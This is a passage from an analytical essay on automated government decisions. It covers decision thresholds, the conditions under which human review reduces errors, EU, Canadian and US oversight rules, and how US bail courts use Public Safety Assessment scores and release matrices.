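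The first condition has legislators decide separately for each field whether to allow automation, whereas the Finnish Act gives one general permission with conditions attached. In public broadcasting, for example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue licence fee notices automatically, again only where no discretion or margin of assessment exists. Automation suits this fee well because nearly every household owes it at a flat rate, so issuing a notice takes little judgement.

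The official in the first housing office had discretion over stopping payment, so section 35a would keep the final decision with her. It would not cover the threshold for sending her the file, because opening an investigation is probably not an administrative act. German and Finnish law therefore leave much the same gap, though in different ways.

A fixed rule can also miss facts that matter. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied the section 35a test and added a duty for authorities that issue decisions automatically to take into account significant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would not have found. Under this duty, the office would have had to consider the care worker's explanation of her two paydays. The duty would help less if nobody had told her that her pay dates were the problem.

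The German government wants to use AI on cases that section 35a would mostly exclude from full automation. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports that the cabinet agreed on 29 July to let authorities use AI in processing asylum applications, with a human making the final decision. Asylum cases often depend on whether an official believes the applicant, so it makes sense to leave that decision to a person. But an AI system could still affect which files officials see first and which contradictions they notice, and a rule about the final decision does not settle who chooses the settings that control this.

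### Australia's unfinished rules

Australia has no general law of this kind, although a royal commission recommended one in 2023 after Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme. In July 2026 the federal government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in the lead, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who had published her own proposals in March, responded in August in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026). She welcomed the minister's interest in some of her recommendations but said that the government had put no policy in place. In September, Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) went further, saying there was "still no government commitment" to transparency or safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the July report, unless Medical Republic meant a binding commitment to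 particular measures.

On 7 September Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would set one mandatory standard for the whole government, requiring agencies to disclose where they use automation, provide human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and offer a right to fast review. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) adds that agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome.

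Her main example is aged care funding. She says an algorithm decided it for most of a year and no human could override the result until pressure in the Senate forced a change. The change covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) raised the same failure when it criticised a bill affecting the national disability insurance scheme. It objected that the bill would remove many of the protections people have when a human decides, and contrasted this with automating only "simple, non-discretionary decisions", a distinction close to the German and Finnish one.

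The main duties in Chaney's bill concern what happens when a system gets a case wrong, whereas Finnish and German law limits which cases a fixed rule may conclude. An override helps someone whose care package is too small more than a well-documented rule does, but it corrects only one case at a time. If an agency had set its threshold at 0.2 and the public would have preferred 0.8, officials would have to correct the cases of 1,400 innocent claimants one by one, and most would have been investigated before anyone could help. A complete law would need both kinds of provision. Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, also calls for "decision-level controls", which could include approval of the threshold if Parliament wrote that into the law.

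Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, so the bill's main effect may be to put pressure on the Attorney-General. Chaney also reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Her consultation centred on her own constituency, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion.

### Thresholds that come with the purchase

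Even a careful law has little effect if nobody notices that the threshold is a choice. Much standard software labels a case positive when its probability passes 0.5, unless someone changes the setting. This default treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, though it looks neutral. In the office with 10,000 claims, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as 0.8. An agency that kept the default would leave alone the 2,000 claims in the middle group, which contain 600 errors, and its managers might never learn that they could have chosen a different threshold.

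A supplier may have its own reasons for choosing a threshold. If it has promised savings, it could set a low threshold that finds more errors but also flags more innocent claimants, who would not appear in its sales figures. If customers have complained about false alarms, it might raise the threshold. Neither decision is necessarily dishonest, but in both cases a company is setting public policy without being asked to.

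To choose for itself, the agency needs to know how many mistakes of each kind the system would make. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what suppliers to American local governments disclose on a form with 23 open questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the team interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

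Suppliers were best at describing what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on that. Twenty-two forms got the lowest mark on training data. Suppliers reported no performance results on 21 forms, and on 18 of those they named a measure without giving a number. When they gave figures, they often left out what they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an agency could not repeat them.

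An accuracy figure would not help much. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 sorts 81% of claims correctly and a threshold of 0.8 sorts 89%. A program that flagged nobody would sort 82% correctly, more than the lower threshold does, but would find no errors. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a buyer who picks the most accurate product makes the same trade-off between them as the default threshold of 0.5.

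The study provides only limited evidence about benefits or bail. Many of the products did lower-stakes work, such as helping with permits or answering residents' questions. The forms were voluntary and mostly public, and the suppliers may know more than they wrote. Several told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors, which would explain the gaps even if they weren't trying to hide bad results. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment.

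Who takes part in that conversation also matters. The ten public-sector interviewees worked mostly in IT, privacy, procurement and finance. One finance specialist did not want to get technical and asked only how a product "solves the problem". That is a fair question for a buyer, but somebody also has to ask how many innocent people the product will cause trouble for. Those who run the benefit are usually the people who could answer that, and a purchase can easily go through without them. Kuehnert and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Mulligan and Bamberger, who argue that systems acquired this way effectively "make policy".

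The agency could prevent much of this by writing a contract that requires the supplier to run the system on the agency's own past cases and report both kinds of mistake at several thresholds, as in the table above. The managers responsible for the benefit would then choose a threshold and sign for it. This would cost little beyond reinvestigating a random sample of past cases, as the auditor did in the first housing office.

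### A tool that stopped recommending release

An agency can also deliberately change policy through the tool's settings. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment to help officers decide whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool used to recommend either detention or release, but the agency removed the release recommendation in 2017. Officers could still release people after the change.

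The reviewing official formally kept her power. But releasing a low-risk person, which had once followed the recommendation, now meant departing from it, so an officer who worried about being blamed for a bad release had a new reason to detain. In the formula, a rule that never proposes release gives almost no weight to needless detention. If that weight, c_FP, is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any risk is enough to meet it.

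An elected government may decide, within the law, to detain more people, and officials should then carry out that decision. The objection is that the agency made the decision inside a tool whose output officers and courts could mistake for an assessment of the individual. If the agency had published a rule that officers should detain by default, people could have challenged it in court or argued about it in Congress, but the change was much harder to see as a software edit.

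### Policy inside the score

A critic could accept everything so far but object that policy is also made before managers argue about 0.2 and 0.8, when someone chooses what the model predicts and which records it learns from. On this view, separating the recommendation from the rule makes the score seem neutral when it is not.

The critic is right about the score, which depends on what "error" means in the housing office's model. If the model predicts any discrepancy between declared and recorded income, the care worker's two paydays raise her score. If it predicts deliberate misreporting, they should count for much less. A developer may have picked the definition that determines her position because the data for it were easy to get.

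Sometimes no threshold can make up for the choice of what a model is trained to find. Suppose an office miscalculates some households' rent and pays them too little. A model trained to find overpayments is not designed to rank these households highly, so managers could adjust the threshold repeatedly without finding them. The earlier decision to look for overpayments limits their options. Kuehnert and colleagues point to American research on how such design choices embed value judgements in social services and criminal justice.

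People can write these choices down, approve them and publish them too. For the housing office, a single page signed by a named manager would cover the main ones. It would state what the model predicts (overpayments above a given sum), which years of investigations it learned from, which personal details the developers left out, and where the threshold lies and why. Finland already requires something similar for fixed rules, and some American courts publish the matrix that turns bail scores into proposed release conditions.

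This reply seems enough to preserve the distinction, with some limits. Nobody chooses the weights in a learned model one by one, so the page could cover the target, the data and the test results but not every step between them. Under the Finnish Act, the approver checks that the rules are lawful, which is a narrower question than whether finding 600 errors justifies the burden on 1,400 innocent households. A manager who signs for a target she does not understand is also no better placed than the official with 67 seconds per file. Publishing the threshold carries a smaller risk, since people who intend to cheat could try to stay just under it. An office worried about that could publish the expected mistakes and give the exact threshold only to its auditor.

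The objection means that both the threshold and what the model predicts need approval. The threshold is easier to govern, because a manager with no technical training can understand the table and change the figure in an afternoon. Changing what the model predicts may take months and new data, so the office needs to get that choice approved before anyone builds the model or signs a contract for it.

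Finland may soon have to decide whether its approach can extend this far. In its programme, the government promises to enable authorities to make decisions with AI. The justice ministry (Oikeusministeriö) set up a study in *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) of what the law would need to require, from the opening of a case to the final decision. The ministry noted that authorities had so far put forward few concrete needs for AI in decision-making. It wants an interim report with examples from the administration by the end of 2026, and the study runs until the end of 2027.

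## Human oversight: what the official must be able to do

A manager who approves a threshold accepts that some recommendations above it will be wrong. Governments mostly rely on the reviewing official to catch those mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether she can.

Two recent definitions of effective oversight are based on results. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under either definition, an official who reads every file conscientiously but never improves a decision has not provided effective oversight.

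### Five conditions for effective review

An official is unlikely to improve decisions unless she has a distinct role, independent information, enough time, authority, and the freedom to disagree without penalty.

The official also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong. In the first housing office, most flagged claims were correct and unusual pay dates raised the score. A general course on AI would not have taught the official there either of these facts.

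Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch regulator, in guidance from July 2025, expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. This is a higher standard than looking beyond its output. An official who reread payslips the model had already processed would only be checking its work, and she might have to telephone the care worker to learn something new.

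The time the official needs depends on how hard that information is to get. If the claimant doesn't answer until the afternoon, even ten minutes per file will not be enough, so she must be able to put the file aside without missing a target.

Officials may lack authority in practice even when the law grants it. The EDPS points out that they may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data. Other reviewers are never given authority. When Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

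Even if an override takes no extra paperwork, officials may avoid it because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves right. An official who overrides a recommendation to stop a payment may be blamed if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, because the file shows her override. If she follows the recommendation and the claim was correct, the claimant may give up, and nobody learns of the mistake.

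These conditions can easily fail together. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may provide for a person "in the loop" who in practice has little time, information or authority. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes such systems sound safer than they are.

### When review reduces error

Even an official who meets all five conditions can make decisions worse, because she can override recommendations that were right. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that officials correct, and o the share of right recommendations that they spoil by overriding them. The errors left after review are the wrong recommendations they missed plus the right ones they spoiled:

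error after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × o

Without review, the error rate is e. Review therefore reduces error only if

e × d > (1 − e) × o

The left side is the share of all cases in which officials correct a wrong recommendation, and the right side is the share in which they overturn a correct one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, and two officials each review them.

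| | Careful official (d = 80%, o = 5%) | Inattentive official (d = 5%, o = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 | 5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 45 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 65 | 104 |

The careful official cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.5%. The inattentive official raises it to 10.4%, even though she rarely changes a recommendation. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so wrongly changing even 1% of the correct ones adds more errors than her few corrections remove.

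Dividing both sides of the condition by e × o gives d / o > (1 − e) / e, so useful review becomes harder as the system makes fewer errors. When 10% of recommendations are wrong, officials must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one, and when 1% are wrong, more than 99 times as likely.

When a system is poor, almost any attention from officials improves the results. In the first housing office, 400 of the 600 recommendations to stop payment were wrong. Officials corrected 140 of those (35%) and wrongly changed 10 of the 200 right ones (5%). This cut the error rate from 67% to 45%, which is a large improvement but still a bad result.

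The formula counts every mistake equally, which an agency may not want. Suppose the system recommended stopping a payment in all 1,000 cases in the table. The inattentive official then saved five households from losing money they were owed and let nine faulty claims continue. If wrongly stopping a payment does twice as much harm as letting a faulty claim continue, her review did slightly more good than harm.

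Making fewer mistakes than the system is also a fairly weak standard. The most demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, in which people and the system together do better than either would alone. The careful official's 6.5% error rate is lower than the system's 10%, but if officials who never saw a recommendation would have made mistakes in only 5% of cases, the recommendations made decisions worse. An agency can test this by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases.

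All of this assumes that each case has a right answer. There usually is one when the question is whether a claimant was overpaid, but there may not be when it is whether a family in debt should get a discretionary grant. Two sensible officials could disagree about the grant without either being wrong, so an agency would have to judge their reviews by the quality of their reasons.

### What the adherence rate hides

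Agencies can rarely observe d and o directly, and they can't infer them from the adherence rate alone. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and officials in both override 20 recommendations, an adherence rate of 98%. In the first office, the system is wrong in 20 cases. Officials correct 16 of those and wrongly override four correct recommendations, which leaves eight errors. In the second, the system is wrong in 100 cases and officials choose their 20 overrides roughly at random. They can expect to correct two errors and create 18, which leaves 116. The adherence rate is the same in both offices, even though the first has a more accurate system and more attentive officials.

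A high rate of agreement with a tool is easy to misread. From 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, and it may have been, but officers would also have frequently followed an accurate tool. To tell which it was, someone would have to check the outcomes of the cases where officers agreed with the tool. Still, EDPS sensibly advises agencies to treat a system as if it were deciding alone if officials rely heavily on its recommendations.

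An overall rate can also hide selective adherence, in which officials follow recommendations that fit what they already believe about a group and override those that don't. The first housing office had 150 overrides in 600 cases. If the flagged claimants came equally from two neighbourhoods, officials might have overridden 105 recommendations in one and 45 in the other, and the adherence rate would still be 75%. An auditor should want to know about that gap, although it would not prove prejudice, because the model could be wrong more often about one neighbourhood.

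### How well people catch mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares what governments expect of reviewing officials with what research suggests people can do. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts Green collected, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These proportions may not hold for policies in general, because he did not take a random sample and ten of the documents concern American risk tools he chose because they were controversial. More importantly, none of the policies defines meaningful oversight or requires anyone to test, before deployment, how well people and the system work together.

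Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches expects. Part of the reason is automation bias, which takes two forms. An official makes an omission error if she fails to act because the system raised no alert, and a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Research from 1999 and 2010 found that training could reduce the bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the output. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

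In the experiments Green reviews, algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but they typically misjudged when to depart from it. Some participants also showed racial bias in how they used the advice, a pattern close to selective adherence. American bail judges have shown similar problems.

A recommendation can also change how an official weighs different considerations. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. The adherence rate would not reveal this, because an official may sincerely believe she weighed everything herself.

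Some evidence is more encouraging. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Staff deciding whether to investigate a family probably knew the caller's allegations as well as the tool's score, so they may have had more independent information than people in most experiments. One favourable case cannot outweigh the rest of the research, but it suggests that the conditions in which staff work affect how well they catch errors.

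Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a 2023 *Radiology* study described by EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They had the image in front of them, which is better independent evidence than many benefits officials get.

Wilson and colleagues summarise the broadest evidence, a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on decision tasks but improved it on creative ones. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than people, and improved it where the AI was not. This fits the formula, since an accurate system leaves few mistakes to catch and many correct answers that a reviewer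 could wrongly change. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, so the results may understate how hard it now is to review such systems usefully.

Much of this research used lay people or simulated tasks, so it cannot show how a trained official with the payslips and enough time would perform. But it is a good reason for agencies to measure her performance before they rely on it.

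### What three governments require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the agency. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended law, still has that wording.

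Making officials aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because the bias persists even when people are told to verify the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness duty is to enforce and argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier that adds an on-screen warning still has no control over the daily quota in a benefits office.

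The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each catches 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both, compared with 20% for one person. But at least one of them rejects almost 10% of true matches, compared with 5% for one person. The benefit shrinks if both see the same high confidence score first, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use such systems in these areas.

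None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the changes were needed partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Articles 14 and 26, though data protection law would still apply.

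Canada instead varies its requirements according to a decision's likely impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version available in April 2024, sets four impact levels, from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the process must have specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also increase with the level. Level II requires documentation, Level III adds courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an officer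 sign off on the system's output.

For high-impact uses of AI, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 already requires American agencies to provide periodic training specific to the system, "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits significant harm. It does not explain what makes oversight suitable. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to document these practices and must stop using a system that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

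| Condition | EU AI Act | Canada's directive (April 2024) | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | The system must enable it, and the agency must assign trained people | Documentation from Level II, courses from Level III | Periodic training specific to the system |
| Information beyond the output | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Time | Not specified, unless "support" includes it | Not specified | Not specified |
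| Authority | Ability to disregard, override or reverse | Human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | "Suitable" oversight and intervention |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

All three deal with training and authority, which an agency can demonstrate with a certificate and a job description. They leave out conditions that are harder to meet, such as enough time for each file, because an agency may have to hire more officials or accept fewer closed cases. An official could therefore meet the explicit requirements of all three and still have only 67 seconds per file.

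Guidance can fill some of the gap. In a May 2026 checklist, EDPS (2026) advises more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk decisions and lighter arrangements for others. According to DLA Piper, the checklist also covers whether an organisation keeps logs, analyses the causes of failures and lets operators suspend or disregard outputs. Checking these things is more useful than checking whether a human is involved, because the answers depend on what the agency does each day.

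### Designing the review

An agency can have officials make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to work in this order. In the housing office, the official would open the care worker's payslips, record a provisional decision to continue payment, and only then see the score of 78. If the two conflicted, she would review the case again. The office would also learn how often the score changed officials' minds, and whether their decisions improved as a result.

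This takes longer than reacting to a recommendation, so an agency might reserve it for decisions that could do serious harm. It also works less well where officials see only flagged files, because they know the model's view before they open one. Such an office could mix in one unflagged claim for every five flagged ones. At the first office's error rates, the extra 120 claims would also contain about four errors that the model had missed.

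Some agencies require officials to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green cites Allegheny County's documents, among others, as examples of this practice, and thinks researchers should evaluate it. The rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages good ones. Suppose it cut the share of correct recommendations that the careful official spoils from 5% to 2%. If she then corrected 60% of the wrong ones instead of 80%, the error rate would fall from 6.5% to 5.8%. If she corrected only 50%, it would rise to 6.8%.

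Requiring officials to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation removes the incentive to accept it. One sentence is enough if it has to mention a fact from the file, such as "paid on 1 and 29 October". An official who wants to stop payment would also have to cite something other than the score. Some officials will paste the same sentence into every file, but an auditor can search for repeated text.

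An agency can calculate how many officials it needs from the time a proper check takes. If each check takes 12 minutes, an official can do about 37 in a day of seven and a half hours, and checking 400 files in a day would take 11 officials. An agency that cannot afford them could raise the threshold so that fewer files arrive, or check a random sample and admit that the system decides the rest. Claimants would then at least know which safeguards they need.

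It is less clear whether the official should see an explanation of the recommendation. EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level and a clear rationale. But in the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more, and greater transparency about a model made its mistakes harder to detect. The kind of explanation may matter. An official who reads "Recorded income doubled in October" can check the payslips, but a list of the model's weights gives her nothing to check. Green also suggests trying tools that support a decision without recommending one. For example, a tool could report the change in October income without adding "stop payment".

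An agency could measure d and o directly by planting test files with known answers in the normal queue, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones, and counting the overrides. If officials corrected 40 of 50 wrong recommendations, the estimate of d would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Estimating o takes more cases because overrides of right recommendations are rarer. If officials overrode 20 of 400 right recommendations, the estimate would be 5%, give or take about two points.

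The planted mistakes must resemble real ones. Absurd errors, such as a claimant aged 200, would make officials look more vigilant than they are, so it would be better to adapt old cases in which an appeal or audit exposed a mistake. The agency must also make sure that a planted file cannot affect a real claimant. Officials should know that the tests happen, and managers should use the results to judge the review process before they judge individuals. Otherwise staff may start overriding anything that looks like a test.

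### Proving that oversight works

Green doubts that better design can fully solve the problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions. He also thinks that the promise of oversight makes it easier to accept systems that should not be in use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless.

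He proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first show that the use does not cross a red line, such as a ban on police facial recognition. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

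If officials are to oversee the system, the agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring them and evidence that they can oversee it, from experiments first with lay people and then with practitioners. It would then publish its report and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

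Canada's directive had some of these elements in 2024. For systems at Level II or above, agencies had to publish an expert review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. But the directive lacked the most useful part of Green's proposal, a requirement for evidence that officials could catch the system's mistakes.

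One objection is that Green puts the burden of proof almost entirely on the new system. Officials also make mistakes, and nobody required an experiment before letting them decide alone. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If approval takes two years and the old procedure was worse, claimants get worse decisions for those two years. He could reply that the stakes justify caution and that agencies can improve the old procedure in the meantime, but this is less persuasive where the old procedure is known to be poor. A fairer test would also measure the officials' existing error rate and require the new arrangement to have a lower one.

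Laboratory results may also fail to predict what happens in an office. Green acknowledges that judges' use of algorithms can change over time and that local details affect how practitioners respond. A new version of the model could make the original experiment irrelevant within months. His plan for continued monitoring helps, but the initial approval would rest on laboratory results, which are weaker evidence.

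The result of his scheme for discretion and trustworthiness also depends on which decision the agency describes. In the housing office, stopping someone's rent requires discretion, so an unreliable score should not be used for that decision. Choosing which files to open requires much less discretion, and the same score did this far better than random selection. An agency could make its system look acceptable by describing only the choice of files, even if officials in practice treated the score as a reason to stop payment.

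Public approval may not protect the people whom a benefits system flags. They are usually a small minority, and voters may be willing to let the system trouble innocent claimants if they think it catches cheats. A council vote would give the system more legitimacy without making it fairer. The number of systems is also a problem. American agencies listed 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and few members of the public would comment on most of them. Elected bodies seem better suited to approving a system's purpose and the balance between wrongly flagging people and missing real cases than to judging whether officials can review it.

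There is a stronger case for demanding evidence than for holding a public vote on every system. An agency could begin with a limited trial, withhold the system's output in some cases, plant test files, and expand only if decisions improved. This would address much of the worry about laboratory evidence and keep the old procedure running for comparison. OMB's memorandum exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum safeguards, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. OMB could reasonably make the exemption conditional on measuring how many mistakes officials correct and how many they add, since this is easiest to find out during a pilot.

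## Bail decisions in the United States: the four roles in practice

American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on what officials do with a recommendation. After an arrest, a judge decides, often in a few minutes, whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Defendants who stay in jail can lose their jobs and homes, and they plead guilty more often than those who go home. Many judges now see a risk score before they decide. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most useful example here because its promoters set out in writing who should do what.

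### From nine facts to a judge's order

Pretrial staff, who prepare cases for the judge, start with nine facts about the defendant. These are age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and time served. Staff turn these into points on three scales, which predict whether the defendant will miss a court date ("failure to appear", or FTA), be arrested for a new offence ("new criminal activity", or NCA) or be arrested for a violent one. The points become scores from 1 to 6, and a violence score of 4 or more adds a flag.

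*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that more than 40 counties use the PSA and that its weights came from a regression on 750,000 observations. Anyone can check a score by hand. The PSA's predictions are useful but far from certain. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites accuracy figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Such a tool ranks a defendant who goes on to fail as riskier than one who does not 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

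To turn scores into conditions, each court writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches pairs of FTA and NCA scores to levels of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a programme that helps courts adopt the PSA, recommends in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a local policy team write the matrix. The team includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and pretrial and jail staff. Staff look up each defendant's scores in the matrix and make a recommendation, and the judge can depart from it. The policy team should meet regularly to review outcomes and revise the matrix.

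The scores are therefore a recommendation, the matrix is a policy rule and the judge is the reviewing official. The conditions in the matrix are defaults. APPR calls them "presumptive", meaning that local officials consider them typically appropriate when they know nothing else about the case, and says that courts should not view them as recommendations.

The matrix omits detention by design. State law determines who can be detained, and APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* says that PSA results should not determine whether a judge releases or detains someone. The judge should decide that at a hearing where the defendant has a lawyer, and should use the matrix only for people she has decided to release.

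### The same scores in New Orleans and Calaveras County

Two published matrices show how much the local team decides: the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* and *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department in California. Suppose a defendant scores 4 for both failure to appear (FTA) and new criminal activity (NCA).

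| | New Orleans | Calaveras County |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Proposed outcome | Release with intensive supervision | Release with the conditions that the law requires |
| Regular contact | Two meetings and two phone calls a month | None |
| Other measures | Text reminders, monthly checks for new arrests | Court-date notices |

The defendant has the same predicted risk in both places. Calaveras prints the odds beside the scores, a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 68% chance of avoiding arrest. New Orleans puts him at its second-highest level, while Calaveras puts him at its lowest. Even the highest level in Calaveras, which adds phone check-ins and one office visit a month, involves less contact than he would have in New Orleans. If he also had a violence flag, New Orleans would move him to Level 5 and propose a detention hearing, although APPR keeps detention out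 of the matrix.

Both matrices can be reasonable, because New Orleans may have more supervision staff, or its officials may worry more about missed court dates. Research doesn't establish which is better. APPR cites two studies in which monitoring improved court attendance mainly among people at moderate or higher risk, which gives some support to New Orleans's approach, but it says studies have failed to show that monitoring reduces arrests. Neither matrix is dated, and Calaveras labels its own a sample, so current practice in both places may differ from what the matrices show.

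### Who decided on detention?

*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people with cases from 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the PSA.

| | Judge detained | Judge released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recommended detention | 2,984 | 3,635 | 6,619 |
| Staff recommended release | 352 | 1,515 | 1,867 |
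| Total | 3,336 | 5,150 | 8,486 |

Staff recommended detention for 78% of defendants, but judges detained only 39%. Judges followed the staff recommendation in 53% of cases, only 9 percentage points more than if they had detained the same number of people at random (44%). They followed 81% of the recommendations to release but only 45% of those to detain.

The 78% is the most surprising figure because the matrix contains no recommendation to detain anyone. Bechtel and colleagues explain in a footnote that staff could still recommend detention and record it in the data system. Staff did so for 52% of people with the lowest possible FTA score, so high scores alone don't explain the recommendations. The charge probably mattered, since staff recommended detention for 84% of people accused of violent offences and 62% of those accused of public order offences. Local law or office habit may also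 have mattered, but the study doesn't identify the rule that staff followed.

The county's matrix therefore covered what conditions people should face after release, but not the more serious question of who should stay in jail. On that question, the pretrial office in effect made its own policy, and judges replaced it with a more lenient one, case by case. Although different people filled the roles, those who were supposed to apply a rule seem to have made the rule themselves.

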